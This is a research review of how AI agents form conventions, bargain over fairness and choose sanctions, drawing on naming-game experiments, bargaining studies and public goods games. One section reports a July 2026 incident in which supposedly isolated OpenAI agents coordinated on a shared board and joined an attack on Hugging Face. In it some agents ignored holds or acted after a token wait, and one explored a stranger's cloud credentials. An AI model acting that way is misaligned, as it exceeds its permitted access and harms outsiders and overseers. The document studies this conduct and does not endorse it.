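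They prove that such an arrangement can last once it exists, but they don't explain how a group would arrive at it. Their model also requires every buyer to take part in the punishment, so no buyer is tempted to leave it to others. If five boycotters out of ten buyers were enough, each buyer would prefer to be one of the five who keep buying.

AI agents would need a shared classification too. Agents in a shared laboratory might all accept the rule "do not cancel another user's job" and still disagree about whether it protects a job that has crashed. Hadfield and Weingast call an order "legal" only if an identifiable body deliberately chooses the classification, as agents would if they adopted rules by vote. In a spontaneous social order, the classification develops from the members' dealings with one another.

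### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes the clearest experiment on conventions among language models. The experimenters repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, including its partners' choices. The instructions described a game with one partner and didn't mention a group, so no agent was trying to create a group-wide convention.

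Two agents choosing letters at random would match once in ten attempts and lose 35 points each on average. But in groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all agents were using the same letter by about the 15th population round, a unit of time adjusted for group size. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus at a similar speed by this measure. So did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

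The agents settled on a shared letter by repeating choices that matched their partner's and switching after choices that didn't. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched letters 97.3% of the time if it had failed. A slightly more common letter produces more matches, so agents are more likely to keep it.

This is a much better result than Berdoz and colleagues got when they asked small models to agree on a number, where most groups ran out of time. It probably matters that agents in the naming game never have to declare that they have finished, so an agent can't hold up the group by waiting for more certainty.

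### Collective bias

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all ten are equally good and each should win about a tenth of the time. Sometimes the reason was an obvious individual preference. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them began with A, and their groups settled on A. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had no detectable preference. Ashery and colleagues showed this most clearly by offering agents only Q and M.

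| Model | Single agents choosing M with no history | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The evidence is weak for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, a split that could easily be due to chance.

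The bias came from how agents reacted to confusing experiences. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When Ashery and colleagues swapped the letters throughout this history, the agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the agent had treated the letters alike. By their third interaction, Llama 3.1 agents were choosing M about 56% of the time overall, and repeated interaction then turned this modest lead into unanimity.

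A single agent doesn't show the bias when its memory is empty, but it does when researchers give it certain histories. Developers could look for such biases by testing one agent with many histories, but there are soon too many to test. Five remembered interactions can take 1,024 forms (4⁵) when agents choose between two letters, and ten billion (100⁵) when they choose among ten. Running whole groups, as Ashery and colleagues recommend, may be more practical. Such tests would matter most where the options are less harmless than letters, for instance if agents were settling on whose requests to handle first.

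### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then started groups with a settled convention and added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole group to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
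| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. At the other extreme, overturning M in a group of 24 Llama 2 agents took 16 committed agents, so no minority could do it. An earlier laboratory experiment with people found that the committed share needed to overturn a convention was about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. The language models varied much more than that, and the same model could be easy or hard to move depending on which letter it started with.

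Some of the variation comes from the set-up. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and were run three times per condition instead of ten. So comparing M and Q within each model is more reliable than comparing different models.

The committed agents only repeated a letter, without arguing or deceiving anyone. A faulty agent could do this as easily as a hostile one. An attacker might therefore need to control very few agents to change a convention, if the others already leaned towards the alternative it chose.

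All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and each group consisted of copies of one model meeting at random. Agents from several developers, or agents that mostly deal with the same few partners, might converge more slowly or split into camps with different conventions. Ashery and colleagues also report that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent, accepting a loss to reduce the partner's score even though the two always won or lost the same amount.

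### Learning to punish

Researchers studied norms in simpler artificial agents before language models became common. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained neural networks in a small simulated world. The networks started with no knowledge of language, rules or punishment, and learned by trial and error from the points they received.

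Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated world eating berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm. Agents could also fire a beam at one another. The agent that fired normally lost 20 points, and the target lost 35.

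In some groups, the experimenters made pink berries taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, since the target lost 35, but groups with the taboo eventually earned more than groups without it. Punishment gave agents an immediate reason to avoid the poison, which agents without a taboo never learned to do.

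Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. They call this a "silly rule", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019). That paper suggested that AI systems may need to represent such rules to fit into human societies. Human examples include bans on certain clothes, gestures or foods. For part of the training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though enforcing a pointless rule should be a waste.

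The agents had to learn skills in a particular order. They first stopped attacking agents that had done nothing wrong, then got better at catching those that had, and only then learned to avoid the taboo berries. Agents with two taboos broke them more often early on, which gave them more chances to practise enforcement. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

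The advantage was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in three of them, or in two after correcting for the ten comparisons. The advantage also depended on slow learning by trial and error. A language model can understand from a sentence that pink berries are forbidden, so it may gain little from this kind of practice.

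These agents didn't invent their norms either. The experimenters decided which berries were taboo, the simulation identified every offender without error, and agents received a reward for punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medieval Iceland, where a law speaker could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to act against the offender. The experiment doesn't test whether agents would agree among themselves on what is taboo, or whether they would punish anyone when doing so left them worse off.

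*The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* describes a later experiment in which an evolutionary program, rather than the researchers, came up with the rules. Learning agents had to divide up jobs in two games, one about maintaining a settlement and one about a common pasture, and the program searched for sanctions that would teach them to fill the right roles. When the search penalised complicated rules, separate runs arrived at similar norms that gave the group close to the best achievable result. Without that penalty, the runs produced a variety of norms. But the program searched on the group's behalf, and agents guided only by their own rewards might not choose the same sanctions.

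### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site, seemed to offer a test outside the laboratory. AI agents post, comment and vote there, while people are only supposed to watch. The site had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number of registered agents above two million.

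Two studies of Moltbook found behaviour that looks like norms. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that most of the site's communities had recognisable posting patterns, and that agents complained when a post broke the local pattern. Many of these complaints were about posts for mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens on the site. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that, among posts telling other agents to do something, those with risky instructions were more likely to attract replies enforcing a norm.

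These studies measured what agents wrote. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* leaves records of the agents' actions to future research, so its results don't show whether a warning stopped any agent from following a risky instruction. A complaint works as a sanction only if the offender, or somebody watching, behaves differently afterwards. Language models were also trained on many arguments from human forums, and could reproduce a moderator's tone even if no norm had formed among them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises this possibility and suggests that the site may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour, with little sustained exchange.

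Humans may have written some of the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users, but a report by the security company Wiz, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls it a network that "any human can control". People could have started a pattern that agents then copied, or posted the complaints themselves. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents form norms on their own.

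### Conventions on an unsanctioned message board

Better evidence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 of its agents from one another, but they shared a message board, and many of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Researchers from the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes several conventions that nobody at OpenAI had designed.

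Mailboxes spread in much the way Lewis's account predicts. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and made a mailbox too, apparently independently. It wanted to reply to a partner by mailbox, but the partner didn't have one yet, so it used the main list. About five hours after that, the partner began using the second agent's mailbox and made its own. Other agents then made mailboxes, copying these two, and one of the new mailboxes collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes accounted for about 19,500 of the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

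The agents also developed labels for managing shared work. They called the agent responsible for a job or file its owner. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. They sent about 3,800 messages for this kind of coordination.

The labels worked well when the agent that owned a shared file stopped responding and the file went missing. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It weighed breaking this rule against leaving the file missing, and looked for a precedent. A third agent had once waited before stepping in during an emergency, so the agent with the copy announced a countdown to give others time to object. Nobody did, and it restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent for taking over and posted that it would hold back its own changes and monitor the target.

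The agents in this case did more than follow a label. They used a past decision to judge when an exception was acceptable, which is a small version of the common logic that Hadfield and Weingast describe. The countdown gave the absent owner a fair chance to object, and the owner's thanks confirmed that it considered the takeover legitimate.

Other agents followed the letter of a rule but defeated its purpose. One announced a risky plan on the board and promised to stop if anyone vetoed it, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. If the one agent with a reason to object had checked the board every ten minutes, it would have had a 1 in 15 chance of seeing the plan in time. The board had no agreed minimum wait, so each agent could decide how long to wait before treating silence as consent.

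Agents also ignored holds. One agent observed that many others were violating a hold and that the queue was probably overwhelmed, but decided to keep respecting the hold. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent, and planned to restore its own version and post a VETO. This would have repaired the damage without penalizing the offender.

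Wijk and colleagues judge that agents followed the conventions sensibly in many cases, but they don't give a rate, so it is unclear whether successes or failures were more common. The conventions protected the agents' projects but not outsiders. One agent that had gained access to someone's cloud credentials reasoned that it was free to explore them because no HOLD applied.

Signed messages came last. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. Since any agent could use any name, some began to publish a public key beside their name and sign their messages. Only the holder of the matching private key could produce the signature, so it proved that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, though not who that was. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the traffic. One agent acted on a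 signed message without checking the signature.

A later group of agents rediscovered the board and copied the practice of signing from messages they found there, so the convention outlasted the agents that started it, as an institution does. The agents chose which practices to adopt and adapted them to the board, but the ideas of ownership, vetoes and public keys came from human organisations and software.

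### From shared interests to conflict

Each of these settings leaves out part of what makes norms hard to maintain. In the naming game, an agent that departs from a settled convention loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent gains by departing from mutual cooperation. Fast agreement on a letter is therefore no evidence that the same agents would keep a rule they would gain by breaking. The agents on the message board mostly wanted the same result, but they still followed their rules less consistently when somebody was in a hurry.

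The experiments on conventions are relevant to conflict because enforcement can also require coordination. In Hadfield and Weingast's market, the buyers have to agree on which acts to punish before a boycott can work, much as agents in the experiments have to agree on a letter. If language models agree on which acts to punish as quickly as they agree on a letter, they would have solved part of the problem of enforcement. They would still have to give something up to punish, and agents with different goals might each push for the rules that suit them.

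Norms may also share the weaknesses of conventions. If one committed agent in 48 can change which letter a group uses, a few agents that benefit from lenient rules might change which acts the group treats as wrongful. Agents that stood to lose from the change would have more reason to resist than agents choosing between Q and M, so it could take a much larger share of committed agents. None of the experiments described here measured that share.

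Evidence from social dilemmas gives little reason to expect cooperative norms to form on their own. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, selfish instructions took over large groups when users could copy whatever had earned the most. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that giving each agent a fixed set of neighbours, which might have helped cooperators protect one another, did not sustain cooperation. A more direct test would let a convention form, then reward some agents for breaking it and let the others give up points to punish them.

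## Would agents with different goals settle on the same rules?

Two agents may both want an agreement and still fail to reach one, because each prefers a different agreement. Suppose A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree. Their Pareto-efficient agreements, in which neither can gain unless the other loses, give A a payoff of x and B a payoff of 10 − x/2, where x is anything from 0 to 10. Each unit B gives up therefore gives A two units, and the agents have to decide how many units B should give up.

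### Competing definitions of a fair deal

In 1950, John Nash proposed that agents choose the agreement with the highest product of their gains, measured from what each gets without an agreement. Here the product is x(10 − x/2), which is highest when x is 10, so A gets 10 and B gets 5. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that each agent get the same fraction of the most it could gain from any agreement. A and B could each gain at most 10, so each gets about 6.7.

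| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.7 | 6.7 | 44.4 | 13.3 |

If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, A demands 10 and B demands 6.7. But B can get only 5 if A gets 10, so they reach no agreement. Both get nothing, which is less than either would have got under the other's rule.

Both agents can give good reasons for their choice. If each unit B gave up were worth only one unit to A, both rules would recommend 5 each. B can argue that when a new technology doubles that value, the Nash rule gives the whole improvement to A, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shares it. A can reply that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on agreements that neither rule would choose. If agreements giving B more than 7.5 became impossible, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would switch to 8 for A and 6 for B, even though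 6.7 each would still be possible. The Nash rule would still recommend 10 for A and 5 for B.

Simpler rules have a different weakness because their choices can depend on the units used to measure payoffs. The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the highest total, which in this case is also the one the Nash rule picks. The egalitarian rule picks the agreement that is best for whoever gets less, which in this case is also the one the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks. But if we measured B's payoffs in units half as large, all of B's numbers would double, and the egalitarian rule would switch to the Nash agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on the units, which matters for agents with different goals because there is no obvious way to compare a planted tree with a sold advertisement.

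### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents on different principles of fairness. In one game, a version of Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach has the higher total, and Stravinsky is more equal. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

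The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to avoid inequality, then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs that had learned the same principle did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different principles did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, some agents punished a partner that had a different idea of fairness because they mistook it for a cheat.

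Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. An agent that noticed its partner following a different principle picked again from its list. Pairs then failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But if one agent accepts two principles and its partner accepts only one of them, the pair always ends up following the partner's favourite. An agent that expects its partner to be flexible therefore has a reason to accept only its own favourite.

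These agents were much simpler than today's language models, and they knew each other's payoffs. Language models can explain what they consider fair, so they should be less likely to mistake a disagreement for cheating, but they would still have an incentive to insist on their own principle.

### Different equilibria and priors

Separately trained agents can clash even if their developers agree about fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk, drawing on a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, attributes this to differences in the equilibria and priors that agents acquire in training. Suppose two agents want to attend a concert together every day, and both think it is fair to alternate between Bach and Stravinsky. If one has learned to start with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, and neither adjusts, they will miss each other every day.

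A short conversation would solve that problem, because neither agent cares much who goes first. Different priors are harder to resolve. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy something worth 100 to its target unless the target hands over 20. The target does better to comply if it thinks the threat has more than a 20% chance of being real. The threatening agent expects the target to put this chance at 30%, so it commits to the threat. But the target puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the first agent carries out a threat that it wouldn't have made if it had known the target's prior. Announcing its prior wouldn't help the target, because the announcement could be a bluff.

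### Reasons to expect convergence

Agents may find it easier to agree when one solution stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. When both sides of a bargaining problem are in the same position, every impartial rule leads to equal treatment, for example by tossing a fair coin. Fairness principles can also rule out extreme proposals when the sides' positions differ. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between an outcome that gives the first player 15 and the second 10, and one that gives the first player 1 and the second 11. The second player prefers the second outcome, but no impartial rule would select it.

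Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may share many focal points, and copies of one model are even more alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, reports that this similarity helps when the copies' interests coincide but can hurt when they need to take different roles. Suppose two copies want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If both reason that they should choose their own favourite, they end up at different concerts. They would need a shared coin toss, or some difference between them, to break the tie.

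Competition may also favour agents that reach deals, because an agent that never compromises loses business. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can change how readily agents agree. Training two small models on examples of negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error led to more deals but reduced that share.

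Competition wouldn't necessarily favour the most accommodating agents. Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The most successful model opened with high demands and conceded gradually, which won it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals. All the models' instructions recommended high opening demands, so some of the difference may come from how well each model followed them.

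Agents could also agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. In the example with A and B, suppose each agent is equally likely to end up in either position. The Nash rule then gives each an average of 7.5, compared with 6.7 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so both should prefer the Nash rule if they care only about their average payoff. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers are in a similar position today, because they don't know which rule would help their future systems most. Developers may find it easier to agree now than their systems would later.

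### Deals between models from different developers

Language models from different developers reach deals in experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate the quantity and price of goods. All 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different developers, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ended in a deal.

The models also leaned towards an even split. In negotiations between copies of the same model, Liang and Xu varied how much each side lost from delay, which should give the more patient side a larger share. When game theory predicted that the buyer would get 13% of the gains, buyers got 40% on average, and when it predicted 91%, they got 71%. All nine models showed this pattern, which is some evidence that equal division is a focal point for models from all three developers.

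But models from different developers split the gains differently. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the leading models faced other developers' models, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller.

The models reached deals despite these differences because at least one side was willing to give way. Unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents, they had not been committed to a principle. A company that keeps getting 27% might switch to another model or instruct its agent to be tougher. If both sides did this, more negotiations could fail.

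Agents can also bargain badly even when they usually reach agreement. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did. Agents also took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory. This delay lost them 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how heavily delay was penalized.

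*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 216 people and also found the models willing to concede. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. People made offers that fitted norms of fairness but were rejected more often. Both groups gained about as much overall. The models may therefore agree more often because they demand less, rather than because they share a better principle.

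*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) suggests that agents are less drawn to equal treatment when their positions differ too much. Two language-model agents behaved alike when the stakes were similar for both, but switched abruptly to pursuing their own payoffs when the gap in stakes became large. Equal treatment may therefore work best as a focal point when most principles of fairness already support it.

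### First movers

An agent can avoid the debate about fairness by committing first, although this may start a commitment race. When the agents meet repeatedly, they also have a reason to hold out. Suppose each gets 3 when they attend its favourite concert together, 2 when they attend the other's, and nothing when they go separately. An agent that refuses to go to its partner's favourite one day loses 2. If its partner then gives in for good, the agent gains 1 on every later day and is ahead after three of those days. As long as both hold out, each loses 2 a day.

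The agents could try to agree on a procedure for choosing the rule, but A would want a procedure that leads to the Nash rule and B would want one that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The agents might still reach agreement if they were willing to argue about which principle is most reasonable and accept the answer, but their training may not have made them willing.

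### Voting cycles

With three or more agents, a majority vote may not decide which rule they adopt. Suppose three agents have to choose a rule for sharing a laboratory's computing budget.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadia's agent** | Equal shares | Earliest deadline first | Most valuable job first |
| **Omar's agent** | Earliest deadline first | Most valuable job first | Equal shares |
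| **Priya's agent** | Most valuable job first | Equal shares | Earliest deadline first |

Nadia's and Priya's agents prefer equal shares to deadlines, Nadia's and Omar's prefer deadlines to value, and Omar's and Priya's prefer value to equal shares. Whichever rule the group adopts, two of the three agents want to replace it with another. Each agent's preferences are consistent, so better reasoning wouldn't end the cycle.

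The group could limit itself to two votes, but then whoever sets the order decides the result. If Nadia's agent set the order, it would start with a vote between deadlines and value. Deadlines would win, then lose to equal shares in the second vote. Omar's and Priya's agents could each get their favourite with a different order, so the three would have to agree on who sets it.

Requiring unanimity stops the cycle, because no majority can overturn a rule that one member wants to keep, but it also lets any agent block an improvement. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested majority rule and unanimity with three copies of a language model, each representing a different group. One copy chose the single plan they voted on. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse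 off. Under unanimity they passed only two, and both helped everyone.

A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often missed deals that would have helped all three groups. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first agent instead proposed one worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. The second agent vetoed it, so the first group got 41 points when it could have had at least 51.

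In 60 games of this kind, the agents adopted a plan that helped everyone only six times. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The proposer could have worked out this information from the payoffs it already had, so many of the failures came from poor reasoning rather than the voting rule. The strongest current models would probably make this mistake less often.

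### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still find ways to make their disagreements less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or give way. If both representatives demand it, the countries go to war.

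Before the representatives decide, the countries agree to send only their leaders, not armies, to make any demand, so nobody fights if both demand the desert. But each country still rewards its representative as if a clash meant war.

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
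| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country is worse off than without the agreement, and both are better off if they would otherwise have gone to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement.

Both countries can accept the agreement even if they disagree about how likely war was without it. If each representative would have made a demand with probability one quarter, which is an equilibrium of this game, the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. A country that is certain the other will give way can also accept, since it still expects 2, but it would reject a coin toss for the desert, which is worth only 1 to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating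 the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that such confidence can block ordinary compromises, and that negotiators may exaggerate it to get a better deal.

The representatives must bargain as if a clash still meant war. If they knew a clash was harmless, both would always demand the desert, and a country that had expected to get 2 would get only 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the representatives treating two games with the same incentives in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed rival.

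AI agents could build a similar safeguard into their code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that have to schedule a meeting between their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, the users don't meet and get nothing. The assistants could instead run programs that check what both would otherwise have done and switch to the third slot if they would have clashed.

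DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to a minimum level. If all of them are willing, each gets at least what it would get from the efficient agreement it likes least, which is 1 for each user here. The main assumption is that an agent doesn't expect its willingness to renegotiate to make others bargain harder.

This minimum can be very low. In the example with A and B, the efficient agreement that A likes least gives A 0, and the one that B likes least gives B 5. If the agents insisted on different rules, B would be guaranteed at least 5, but A could get nothing.

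Agents also have to choose among several safe Pareto improvements. The first assistant could propose that they meet in the first slot whenever they clash. Both users would be better off than if they didn't meet, but the first assistant's user would gain much more. The second assistant would propose the second slot. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because players could use payments to shift the gains from one to another.

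A commitment race can also make agreement harder. In an example from a research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. They could still avoid a war by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated one, but only if their earlier commitments allowed it. An agent might also raise its demand from 50% to 60% because it expects a simulated war to replace a real one. If the other side then refused to take part in the simulation, the higher demand would make a real war more likely.

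## Do AI agents choose enforcement when they write their own rules?

Once agents agree on a rule that some would gain by breaking, such as splitting a computing budget equally, somebody has to punish those that break it.

### Who pays for punishment?

In the public goods game from earlier, four agents have 10 units each, the pot doubles, and an agent gains 5 by keeping its units. If agents can also punish one another after each round, and each unit a punisher spends takes 3 from its target, then spending 2 units takes away 6, more than the free rider gained by keeping its units. If the free rider then contributes from the next round on, the other three agents each get 5 more per round. But only the punisher spends the 2 units, and the other two agents are second-order free riders who benefit from the punishment without spending anything on it.

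The punisher recovers what it spent after one round, so one of the three may be willing to punish, although each would rather wait for another to do it. The problem is harder in larger groups. With 20 agents and the same doubling, a contribution of 10 units returns only 1 to each agent. An agent therefore gains 9 by keeping its units, and making this unprofitable takes 4 units of punishment. The punisher spends 4 and gets back 1 per round, while the 18 other agents get the same 1 without spending anything.

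In a one-round game, punishing a free rider can't raise the punisher's payoff, because the agents have already made their contributions. An agent that cares only about its payoff won't punish, and a free rider that knows this can ignore the threat. The agents could punish anyone who fails to punish, but that would also lower their own payoffs, so they have no more reason to do it. Rewards don't solve the problem either, because somebody has to pay them to every contributor in every round, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone believes it and obeys.

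### People move to the group that punishes

In 2006, the economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to be subject to punishment. They put 84 participants into groups of 12. In each round, every participant joined either a community whose members could punish and reward one another or a community without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Participants were averse to sanctions at first, but nearly all of them eventually moved to the community with sanctions. Its members contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded.

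*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The result held in five, and the effect was weaker but in the same direction in the other two. People can evidently overcome the second-order problem, at least in small groups, because enough of them are willing to pay to punish.

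### Language models with the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models a similar choice. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. Agents that joined the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. The agents couldn't talk, and the experimenters reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

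| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 92.9% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

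Llama-3.3-70B agents chose sanctions as consistently as people did. Agents running o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, mostly avoided sanctions and kept their tokens. When explaining which group they chose, the o1-mini agents cited risk in 37% of cases and a wish to keep the game simple in 27%.

Agents may join a group with sanctions without enforcing its rules. GPT-4o agents nearly always joined but almost never punished. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning always joined but contributed little more than half their tokens.

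Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take the preference for rewards as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence. But in a group that already contributes nearly everything, the models may prefer rewards because punishment destroys tokens. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, the one spent and the three taken.

Punishment can also leave agents worse off than if nobody had contributed. Each agent gets 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The o3-mini agents with high reasoning averaged only 37, although they contributed well over half their tokens. Their contributions should have raised the average to about 47.5, so they appear to have lost more through punishment than they gained by cooperating. The average of 37 comes from a single run.

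All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results are useful mainly as history and as a warning that two models from the same developer can make opposite choices.

### Rules that nobody applied

The agents in that experiment only had to join a group whose sanctions already existed. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents write their own rules from scratch. Six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, played a public goods game, gathered resources on a grid or traded goods. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two changes to the rules, and the group decided by majority vote without debate. The adopted rules then appeared in every agent's instructions.

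In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the shared pot grew by half. An agent could also spend up to 3 tokens to punish another, who lost three times that amount. Across 30 runs, ten for each of three games, no agent proposed a rule telling agents to pay to punish one another.

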